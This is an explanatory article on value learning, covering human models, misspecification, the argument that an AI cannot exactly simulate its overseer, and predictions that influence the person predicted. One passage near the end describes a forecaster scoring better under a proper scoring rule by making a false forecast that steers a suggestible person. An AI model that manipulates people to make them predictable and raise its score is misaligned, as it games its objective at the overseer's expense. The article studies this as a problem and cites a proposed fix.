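# Why an AI cannot exactly represent its human overseer, and what this means for learning human values

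## What a value learner assumes about the person it learns from

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, demonstrations or ratings. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It is meant to help with complex tasks, for which engineers rarely manage to write down a goal that reliably produces the behaviour they want. The overseer is the person, working alone or with software tools, whose behaviour, feedback and corrections the system learns from.

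The system observes the overseer's behaviour but never their values. The goal it should pursue exists, but "it's in the person's head", as Dragan (2023) put it in the talk *Optimized Misalignment*. To infer values from behaviour, the system needs an assumption about how values produce behaviour. According to one argument in alignment theory, this assumption can never be exactly right, because a human is about as complex as the system modelling them and also reacts to it. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some results show that a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a huge error in the inferred values, while others suggest that a rough model is often good enough.

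### Working backwards from a choice

Suppose a traveller who uses a booking assistant books a direct train instead of one that arrives twenty minutes earlier but involves two changes. The reason matters for the assistant's next booking. The traveller may dislike changing trains, or may care most about speed but know that connections can go wrong. Or the faster train may have been at the bottom of the list, where the traveller never saw it.

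A reward function gives outcomes or actions numerical scores that represent what a person wants, such as points added for arriving early and points taken off for each change. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the traveller's booking habits, written out in full, would be a policy. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it is delayed. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten points two steps from now count for 8.1 today. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lays out the standard formalism, in which a course of events is worth the sum of its discounted rewards, and a policy is worth the average of that sum over the courses of events it might lead to.

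The human model, which many papers call a behavioural model, is the assumed rule that turns a reward function into human behaviour. The crudest rule is that people always choose the best option. Under the usual rule, Boltzmann rationality, people can make mistakes but are exponentially more likely to choose better options.

Planning uses such a rule to get from a reward function to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting a human model. Ng and Russell posed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for behaviour they assumed was optimal. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give a machine a reward function to act on. Copying the person's policy was already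 an alternative, but Ng and Russell thought the reward function was often a much more compact description of the behaviour.

A Bayesian learner does the inversion as follows. It starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible descriptions of the world, or of the human, that it can consider, and with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. When the person makes a choice c, the probability of each reward function r changes according to a formula that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*:

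P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The last factor is the prior. The factor before it is the human model, the probability that a person with these values would make this choice.

Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses, "comfort first" and "speed first", and gives each a probability of one half. Its model of the human predicts that a comfort-first traveller books the direct train nine times in ten and a speed-first traveller two times in ten. One direct booking raises the probability of "comfort first" to 82%, and three in a row raise it to 99%. Now suppose that the real traveller cares about speed but books whatever the website lists first, which happens to be the direct train. The assistant updates in the same way, so after three bookings it is 99% sure that the traveller puts comfort first, and it could not have discovered the mistake from those bookings.

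### Ratings, comparisons and the off switch

Developers of language models mostly collect judgments of the model's output, and the inference has the same shape. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then fit a hidden score r to the answers, on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

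σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person will choose. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance, and if answer A leads by two points, it has about an 88% chance. The formula is a human model because it predicts a person's choices from a reward function. Developers fit the reward function to people's actual choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

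Jeon and colleagues extend this reading to many kinds of feedback, treating each as a choice from a set of options, which may be unspoken. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. Someone who gives a thumbs-up prefers what the robot did to what they had expected of it. Someone who hits the off switch prefers that the robot stop there rather than carry on. The set of options is then a further assumption about the person, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that gets an unspoken set wrong may infer the wrong rewards. The assistant made such an assumption when it took for granted that the traveller had seen both trains.

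Even with a correct human model, a value learner may not be able to determine a person's reward function. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no predicted preference, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. A reward function is identifiable if, given a correct human model, unlimited data would single it out. Under most human models, several reward functions fit the same policy, because people can do the same thing from different motives. This ambiguity is a separate problem from a wrong human model, although the two often occur together.

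### Three ways the real person can fall outside the class

A learning problem is realizable if the hypothesis class contains the truth, and a model or prior is misspecified if it leaves the truth out. For a value learner, the truth covers what the person will do, how the person's values lead to it, and what those values are. A class can leave out the truth about any one of these while including the truth about the others.

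The learner may have no hypothesis that predicts the overseer's behaviour exactly. For example, an assistant that considers only travellers with fixed habits cannot correctly describe one who is still finding out which trains run late. That omission is common. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work on inferring rewards from uncertain or error-prone people assumed that their policy stays the same over time. Mismatches in behaviour are also the subject of the argument from human complexity, the difficulty of an overseer who reacts to the AI, and the question of what a Bayesian learner comes to believe when every hypothesis is wrong.

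A value learner's assumption about how values lead to behaviour can be wrong even when its predictions are good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical from behavioural misspecification. Statistical misspecification occurs when the learner's model class is too narrow to represent what the learner has to estimate, such as the person's policy. If the person doesn't decide the way the model assumes, the misspecification is behavioural, and the learner still arrives at a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

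A driving task in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) shows how a wrong assumption about a person can lead a learner to infer the wrong values. The simulated drivers have limited attention, but a standard learner assumes that they notice everything. The experimenters let this learner explain the driving by adding a bonus for crossing patches of ice. It would then conclude that a driver who failed to notice the ice likes it. The paper acknowledges that some sensible-looking reward function of this kind may always fit the behaviour well enough. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of correct values, at least as long as the learner stays in the setting where it collected its data.

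Hardly anyone defends the usual link between preferences and behaviour as literally true. Dragan said of the noisily rational human, "This is completely wrong", while granting that the model can be useful. Skalse and Abate point out that a full account of the link would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and they expect no realistic human model to be free of error. Most of the technical work concerns how much errors in the link change the inferred values, which errors are harmless, whether more data would reveal them, and whether a learner that has the link wrong will still accept correction.

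The last possibility is that no reward function describes what the person wants. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí. The traveller prefers neither. Improving one option slightly, say by taking twenty euros off the Lisbon hotel, tests whether the two are equally good. If they were, the traveller would now prefer Lisbon. Often the traveller still has no preference, and then the options are incomparable. A single score cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

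Feedback forms usually give people no way to say that two options are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that preference datasets force people to pick a winner, and that a fully rational person forced to choose between incomparable options can look like someone who reasons badly. A value learner can therefore mistake a missing preference for noise in the person's choices. The standard comparison model also excludes circular preferences. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, it covers only transitive preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

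Even people who can rank everything may want things that a standard reward function cannot express. Suppose the traveller wants a window seat on exactly one leg of a return trip and does not mind which. The standard kind of reward function, a Markov reward function, scores each leg on its own. If window-then-aisle and aisle-then-window both earn the highest total, the two seats must score the same on each leg, so two window seats also earn the highest total. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove the general point with a task of this form. They also generated random tasks in small artificial worlds, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no matching reward function. Letting the score depend on the whole history of the trip would help in the seat example. But the number of possible histories grows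 very quickly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that a machine could reasonably learn such a function.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a second paper by the pair who studied misspecification, describes other familiar preferences that a Markov reward function typically cannot capture. Someone with several goals may put safety strictly before cost, but a single Markov reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several goals only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. A cautious person may prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Another person may want to always be able to turn back, whether or not they ever do.

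The result is limited, because any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward function. The problem arises when the reward function must also rank the suboptimal policies correctly, which matters because real systems seldom find the best policy. Research on errors in the model of the human mostly ignores this problem. It measures how far the inferred reward function is from the true one, and so assumes that a true one exists.

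### Why a near miss is not enough for the theorems

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a non-zero probability. Kalai and Lehrer introduced the term in game theory in 1993, for players who learn to predict one another over many rounds (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*). The main convergence result for Bayesian learners, the merging-of-opinions theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, relies on this condition. If the prior meets it, the learner's predictions about the entire future get arbitrarily close to the true probabilities as observations accumulate, except in cases that have probability zero.

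Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that the theorem does not require the future to resemble the past, and that it holds even when other agents are learning too. It also covers statements that no finite amount of data could verify. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of the statement that all ravens are black. If the statement is true, the learner's confidence in it approaches certainty, even though the learner has seen only finitely many ravens at any point.

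A tiny grain suffices because the learner's forecast is an average of its hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. If the truth starts with weight w, the average gives any sequence of events at least w times its true probability. So a learner that starts by giving the truth one chance in a million will always give the actual events at least a millionth of their true probability, however long the sequence. This caps the learner's total prediction loss at an amount proportional to log(1/w), a bound that Meulemans and colleagues cite. Lowering w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. At w = 0 the bound is infinite, even if one of the learner's hypotheses is almost right.

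Strictly, the theorem requires slightly less than a grain of truth. It is enough that every event the learner assigns probability zero really has probability zero, including events that span the whole infinite future. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) notes that this condition is also necessary for predictions to merge with the truth in this strong sense. The theorem leaves open whether a learner that fails the condition will still predict well from one day to the next or never settle down.

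The theorem is about predicting behaviour and holds even if the reward function can't be identified, so a learner could forecast every booking perfectly and still not know what the traveller wants. Good forecasts also don't guarantee good decisions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that when one wrong action can do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent may avoid the experiments that would have corrected its prior.

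They also mention in passing that a Bayesian agent generally has to be more powerful than its environment to have a grain of truth. For a value learner, that environment includes the overseer.

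## The argument that a human is as complex as the AI modelling them

A learner needs computing time to evaluate each hypothesis. When the traveller books a train, the booking assistant has to work out how likely that booking was under each description of the traveller. Before it suggests the next trip, it has to predict what the traveller would do if each description were true. The time available therefore limits how complicated a description can be.

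Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, applied this limit to an AI's knowledge of itself in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She said that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, and "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts this more briefly: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's theory, calls the general limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own.

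These statements concern an agent that models itself, or a world that contains it. An overseer is neither, so the argument also needs a claim about how much computation a person takes. For a value learner it has three premises:

1. A learner must be able to evaluate its hypotheses, so each one costs less to run than the learner does.
2. An exact model of a person costs about as much to run as the person.
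3. A person does not cost much less to run than the learner.

If all three premises hold, no hypothesis in the class exactly represents the person. "Less" in the first premise has to mean "much less", because the learner divides its computing time among many hypotheses.

### Running time, description length and data

A hypothesis can be complex in several senses. Kosoy's argument is about running time, the number of operations needed to compute the hypothesis's predictions. Running time can be enormous even when description length, the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down, is small. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation fits on a page, but no computer could finish working out its first move.

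An agent can contain a complete description of itself. A quine is a program that prints its own complete source code, and a program can store and consult its own code in the same way. Self-modelling fails only if the program tries to simulate itself to the end before acting, because the simulated copy would first have to simulate itself, and so on forever. The argument's premises therefore have to be about running time rather than description length.

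Description length also matters because many priors give a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down a probability of about 2^(−L). If that hypothesis is true, the cap on a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss grows in proportion to L. For a person, L could be huge. A brain has something like 10^14 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and one bit for each makes 10^14 bits. If the assistant heard everything the traveller said for eighty years, at 16,000 words a day, it would hear under half a billion words. Even at ten bits a word, that is less than 5 billion bits, about twenty thousand times too few to determine the state of every synapse.

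By that estimate, an exact model of the brain would be out of reach however fast the computer. But the assistant doesn't need to distinguish between two brains that differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, so the synapse count overstates, by an unknown amount, what a value learner has to find out.

The amount of data needed is a quantity of its own, and textbook definitions keep it apart from computing time. In course notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, an algorithm learns a class if some number of examples is enough to make its answer probably approximately correct. It learns the class efficiently only if it also runs in a reasonable time. For a finite class that contains the truth, a standard result puts the sufficient number of random examples at

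m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here N is the number of hypotheses, ε is the maximum allowed error rate, and δ is the risk of exceeding it. With a million hypotheses, an error rate of 5% and a risk of 1%, the learner needs 369 examples. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by a million raises that to only 645. The formula does not depend on how long a hypothesis takes to run.

### Whether a learner has to run its hypotheses

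A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* used this gap to question the first premise. The commenter agreed that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but doubted that learning always requires an exact simulation. On this view, how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn must depend on some measure of the whole class's complexity, not on how much computation any one hypothesis requires.

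The commenter gives an example with two hypotheses about a function that assigns a number to each network of points. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest clique, a set of points that are all linked to one another. The other is that it is the size of the largest independent set, a set in which no two points are linked. Both sizes are NP-hard to compute, which means that no known method handles every large network in a reasonable time. But a learner that can choose which network to ask about needs only one question to tell the hypotheses apart. It can ask about a network of ten points that are all linked to one another. If the answer is 10, the function measures cliques, and if it is 1, the function measures independent sets.

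After that question, the learner has identified the function but still cannot compute it for a large network. Similarly, an assistant might know which of two travellers it was serving but be unable to predict what that traveller would do on a complicated trip. This could be good enough for value learning, since the aim is to find out what the person wants. It also suggests asking about easy cases, such as the fully linked network, where anyone can see what each hypothesis implies. An assistant could show the traveller two trains at the same price, one direct and one faster, and learn more from that choice than from many complicated itineraries.

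A reply in the same thread granted the point about class size but called it mostly immaterial. Outside contrived examples, according to the reply, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. This makes it extremely implausible that any class is possible to specify in practice, is feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the real universe. "Possible to specify" means that engineers can build the learning algorithm without already knowing everything about the universe. They want a learner because they don't know most of what it should find out, so they need a very broad class that assumes little.

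The clique example fails in that respect. One question was enough because somebody had already narrowed the possibilities to two and made sure one was true, which nobody can do for a person.

*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) gives some mathematical support for the word "contrived". Earlier work had produced classes that are learnable from a limited number of examples, but not by any computer program. These classes all depend on some arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. The paper proves that under mild assumptions, such as that a program can list the class, any natural class that is learnable at all is learnable by a program. This supports the reply only in part, because the result is about what programs can do given unlimited time. It does not rule out a natural class that is quick to learn but contains hypotheses that are slow to compute.

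Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, bases the first premise on an agent's need to act. To act nearly optimally, a learner typically has to be able to find a good plan for each of its hypotheses in a reasonable time, and hypotheses that allow this can usually be simulated quickly too. Planning tends to be much harder than simulation. For example, when an agent sees only part of the world's state, simulating the world can be quick while finding a nearly optimal plan is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe means that no efficient method exists.

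Kosoy allows for degenerate exceptions, in which the best plan is easy to find even though simulation is hard. An overseer can be such an exception. For example, an assistant that books whatever train a traveller names does well without needing to know how the traveller decided. The exception no longer applies once the assistant has to choose for the traveller, and making such choices is the main reason to learn values.

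The classes that researchers know how to learn efficiently are also very limited. They include worlds with few states and no irreversible steps, which Kosoy considers too simple to contain sophisticated models of the real world. If irreversible steps are possible, acting nearly optimally is NP-hard even with few hypotheses, all of them deterministic.

So the first premise is a good rule with known exceptions. The reply in the comments, however, is about an exact description of the universe, while a value learner needs only an exact description of a person. That is much less to describe, provided that the learner can treat the rest of the world as input to the person. In practice, it observes little of that input. If a friend tells the traveller over dinner that the connection in Lyon always fails, the conversation affects the next booking, but the assistant didn't hear it. Unless the learner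 records everything that reaches the person's senses, it also has to model some of the surrounding world, and the reply applies fully to that part of the model.

### What an exact copy of a person would cost

The second premise, that predicting a person takes as much computation as being one, is a reasonable guess, but nobody has proved it. Computer scientists have proved, in the time hierarchy theorem, that some tasks need a minimum amount of time whatever program performs them, but no one has shown that predicting human behaviour is such a task. Much of what a brain does never shows in behaviour, and a program that skipped those parts might need much less computation. On the other hand, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so evolution would have favoured brains that did little unnecessary work.

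How good the guess is depends on what the model has to reproduce. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's capabilities. But a machine that plans trips as well as a particular person need not plan the same trips. Estimates from research on brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's activity in software, are more relevant to copying that person.

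According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the hardware requirements for emulation "remain radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. The report cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which puts the requirement for a human brain between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. These figures are for running an emulation, but researchers often also have to fit the model to experimental data first. Fitting can take a lot of computing, which the report leaves out of its estimates. An estimate for a value learner would have to include it, because a value learner's task is to fit a model to a person.

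An exact model must also get every probability exactly right. If the traveller books the direct train 90% of the time, a hypothesis that gives 90.01% is wrong. The assistant would need to see about nine million bookings before the gap was as large as one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Nobody would notice such an error in a human lifetime, but over an infinite future it is enough that the merging-of-opinions theorem no longer applies. How well approximate models work in practice is a separate question.

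### Brains beside data centres

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy drew on more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power is needed to perform tasks as well as the human brain. It concludes that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is more likely than not enough. One method, which adds up the low-level activity of neurons, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for learning and ordinary signalling between neurons. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other signalling processes would not raise these figures by much.

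For comparison, an Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. AI companies were running clusters of 100,000 such chips by 2024, and the largest clusters of 2026 are bigger and use faster chips. Machine-learning clusters typically do not appear in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

A language model needs far less computation to hold one conversation. It performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. A model with 500 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses about 10^14 operations per second.

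| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One conversation with a language model of that size | about 10^14 |
| One H100 chip, at peak | about 10^15 |
| 100,000 H100 chips, at peak | about 10^20 |
| Neuron signalling and learning (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Matching the brain at tasks, more likely than not enough (Open Philanthropy) | 10^15 |
| Emulating a brain, depending on detail (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*) | 10^15 to 10^30 |

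The third premise, that a person is "not much cheaper than the learner", depends on which row stands for the learner. It holds for a single copy of a model talking with the traveller, which uses less computation than Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 for the traveller's brain. If that figure is right, and if a capable mind takes as much computation as a particular one, the premise fails for a large cluster, which uses 100,000 times as much computation as the brain. At the top of the emulation range, the premise holds even for the cluster, because the brain would need ten billion times as much computation as the cluster uses.

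In the AXRP interview, Kosoy discusses a thought experiment about a being that predicts people's choices, and says that brains obey the laws of physics and that a big enough computer could in theory predict everything a person would do. Irreflexivity doesn't rule this out. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other, since each would then have a perfect model of itself. One-way prediction is still possible. So once the AI is much larger than the human, the third premise can be false, and the argument from complexity no longer shows that the exact person is missing from the class.

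Part of the remaining problem is the number of hypotheses. A learner that compares hypotheses by running each one needs enough computing power to run them all. If simulating one person takes 10^15 operations per second, the cluster could simulate 100,000 candidate people at once in real time. That is enough to cover every combination of answers to sixteen yes-or-no questions (65,536) but not seventeen (131,072), and real people differ in far more ways than that.

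Modern systems gradually adjust the parameters of a single network to improve its predictions, instead of running many candidate models side by side. This makes very large model classes practical, but the convergence theorem for Bayesian learners does not cover this method. Even if some setting of the parameters would represent the person exactly, training might never reach it.

An overseer can also become more complex, because someone who checks an AI's work with the help of another AI gives judgments that depend on the second system's output. Unless the learner can see that output and treat it as input, an exact model of the overseer has to include the second system. If people oversee each new AI with tools of about the same size, modelling the person and tools together will always take a lot of computation relative to what the learner has, however little the brain alone requires. The same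 problem arises in theory for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even AIXI cannot fairly assume that its environment is computable, because this would exclude environments that contain other AIXIs. A further difficulty arises when the person reacts to the AI, and more computing power does not remove it.

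This argument does not explain why today's value learners model people incorrectly. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a choice with one subtraction and one exponential. Developers could use human models that need many billions of times more computation before the computation required to simulate a brain became the obstacle. They use Bradley–Terry because it is convenient and because nobody knows how to write down a correct model.

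### Whether value learning needs an exact simulation

To apply Bayes' rule, the assistant needs P(c | r), the probability that a person with values r makes the observed choice c, which doesn't require a copy of the traveller. The assistant also decides how finely to describe the choice. It can record that the traveller booked the direct train and ignore the hour, the typing speed and the three earlier searches. Ignoring these details loses information, since a long hesitation may indicate how close the decision was, but it introduces no error as long as the probabilities for the coarser description are right.

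A simple class of hypotheses can contain an exactly correct description of a complicated thing if the description is coarse enough. For example, if coin tosses are independent and the coin's bias never changes, a class with one hypothesis for each possible bias contains the true probability of heads, even though simulating the muscles and air currents behind each toss would take too much computation. The traveller's bookings could follow an equally simple law for a while, but they will stop following it when the traveller moves house or learns which trains run late.

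Where no simple law exists, the learner may need more than one simulation for each hypothesis. A simulated traveller whose choices are partly random produces one choice per run, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of that choice. Estimating a probability near 90% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 runs. If each run takes as much computation as simulating a whole person, a cluster that can simulate 100,000 people at once can test only about a hundred hypotheses at a time.

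An exact simulation would also fail to show how the traveller would behave with different values, which Bayes' rule requires. If the traveller cares most about speed, a perfect copy would show how they book, but the assistant would also need to compare this with how they would book if comfort came first. The copy has only the traveller's actual values, and these are not labelled, so the assistant would still have to work out which parts of the behaviour express wants and which are mistakes.

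An exact model of the overseer is therefore not enough for value learning, and in easy cases it is not necessary. Leaving the person out of the hypothesis class still causes a problem, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief" in the AXRP interview. All of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are easy to compute, so the agent is certain that the world is easy to compute, and no evidence can change this. A value learner of this kind is equally certain about the overseer. Suppose the traveller avoids a connection after working out that a strike on one line will probably spread to the next. If this reasoning is too complex for any hypothesis in the class, the assistant has to attribute the choice to something else, such as a preference for direct trains or noise. Kosoy's proposal uses credal sets, which let a hypothesis leave part of the behaviour unspecified.

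Researchers who, like Kosoy, want to prove that an AI system is aligned have the strongest reason to care about exactness. There is a rich theory of what happens when every hypothesis is wrong for learners that only predict. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the same situation as much less understood in reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions affect what it sees next.

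## When the human's behaviour depends on the AI's own

An overseer watches what the AI does and forms expectations about it. A traveller who has noticed that the booking assistant lists the cheapest train first may skip the first result, and one who counts on the assistant to rebook missed connections may choose a riskier route. To predict either traveller exactly, the assistant needs an exact model of what that traveller expects it to do.

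Some of this dependence is harmless. The assistant has a record of its own past suggestions, so it can treat them as input to the traveller, like fares or the weather. The hypothesis "after two bad suggestions, the traveller ignores the third" refers to the assistant's behaviour but does not contain a copy of the assistant. The dependence becomes a problem when the traveller predicts the assistant's next move by reproducing its reasoning.

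*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates the regress with two agents. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, she enters the same endless loop as a program that tries to simulate itself before acting. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent expects him to think.

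A faster method than simulation would not solve the problem. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that if a procedure could determine the output of any program, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and did the opposite. People can do the same. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that nobody can tell you what you will do, because you might listen to the prediction and do something else.

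### Forecasts that the person hears

Suppose the assistant announces which of two trains the traveller will book, and the traveller, who dislikes being predictable, books the other one. Either announcement would be wrong, however powerful the assistant's computer.

The assistant can do better by announcing a probability. Let P be the announced probability that the traveller books the direct train, and let R(P) be the actual probability once the traveller has heard the forecast. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. If R(P) = 1 − P for this traveller, a forecast of 90% makes the actual probability 10%, but a forecast of 50% is correct.

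Even a forecast of one half can be wrong. A traveller who takes the fast train whenever P is at least one half, and the direct train otherwise, makes every forecast wrong, because R jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between.

Economists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a public price forecast can come true when suppliers adjust to it. They proved that a correct forecast exists if R(P), the outcome that follows when P is forecast, is a continuous and bounded function of P. When P is a single probability, R(P) − P cannot be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1, so if R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some P, and that P is a correct forecast.

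Finding that forecast is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

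How much this matters depends on how strongly the person reacts. Suppose R(P) = 0.9 − 0.1P. If the assistant ignores the reaction and announces 90%, the traveller books the direct train 81% of the time. If it then announces 81%, the rate becomes 81.9%. By continuing to announce the rate it last observed, the assistant approaches the correct forecast of about 81.8%. With R(P) = 1 − P, the same procedure makes the forecast alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

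A forecaster can also work without a formula for R. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, even if R jumps, though the forecasts may have to be random. For the traveller who defeats every fixed forecast, the assistant could toss a coin and announce either 49% or 51%. The traveller always takes the direct train after the first announcement and never after the second, so the average forecast matches the average outcome. A test that barely distinguishes 49% from 51% detects almost no error. But the forecasts are useless for predicting which train the traveller will take, and Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

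Rewarding accuracy can make matters worse by favouring a false forecast. For a suggestible traveller with R(P) = 0.2 + 0.6P, the only correct forecast is one half. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for direct, 0 for fast), that forecast has an average penalty of 0.25. If the assistant instead forecasts that the traveller will certainly book the direct train, the traveller does so 80% of the time, and the average penalty falls to 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes the traveller easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on AI forecasters, gives the general result in its title. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct once the forecaster has made it. A follow-up by Treutlein and Hudson, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, proposes training the forecaster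 as if its forecasts had no influence on the outcome.

A value learner is meant to act on its forecasts, and its actions can reveal them. If an assistant puts the direct train at the top of the list because it expects the traveller to want it, the traveller can infer that forecast from the list. The next booking then reflects both the traveller's preferences and the order of the list.

### Two learners that predict each other

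The assistant and the traveller learn about each other at the same time. Game theorists study this as a repeated game between players who start out uncertain about each other's strategies.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the optimistic result. Its players repeat the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best strategy given those beliefs. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict one another accurately. Their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

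The hard part is finding a set of strategies for which the grain of truth exists, because the set must include the strategies that players will choose after reasoning about it. Leike and colleagues give a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may lie outside it.

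John Nachbar argued in 1997 that such failures are typical. Foster and Young illustrate the criticism with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each estimates that probability and picks the better reply, which is almost always to choose one side outright rather than at random. The reply changes as the estimates change. So neither player shows heads with a fixed probability, which is the only behaviour the other considers possible.

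Nachbar's theorem, which Wyeth and colleagues summarise, shows that no set of strategies can meet four requirements at once in games such as matching pennies, where a player whose moves are predictable loses. The players should learn to predict each other, and each should always have a nearly best reply in the set. Making a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping the names of the moves, should give another strategy in the set. Finally, for every random strategy, the set should contain a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the random strategy gives some minimum probability.

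Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion can therefore be true but rarely apply. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, went further and dropped all assumptions about the players' priors and learning rules. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are equally good. If a player expects the other to choose heads with probability 0.127, say, the player's tastes for the four prizes must make the two choices equally good at exactly that probability. When tastes vary continuously, the chance of this is zero.

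Both players therefore make definite choices, at least if they think only about the current round. A good predictor would foresee the opponent's choice and reply to it, but for any pair of choices, one player would want to switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly. The full proof covers players who plan ahead and shows that forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

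The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly or almost exactly opposed, and related games. For arbitrary games with random payoffs, Foster and Young prove only that failure has some positive probability. They also assume that the players are perfectly rational. In their later *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players instead choose nearly best replies, test their hypotheses against recent play and replace those that fail. Such players are close to equilibrium most of the time.

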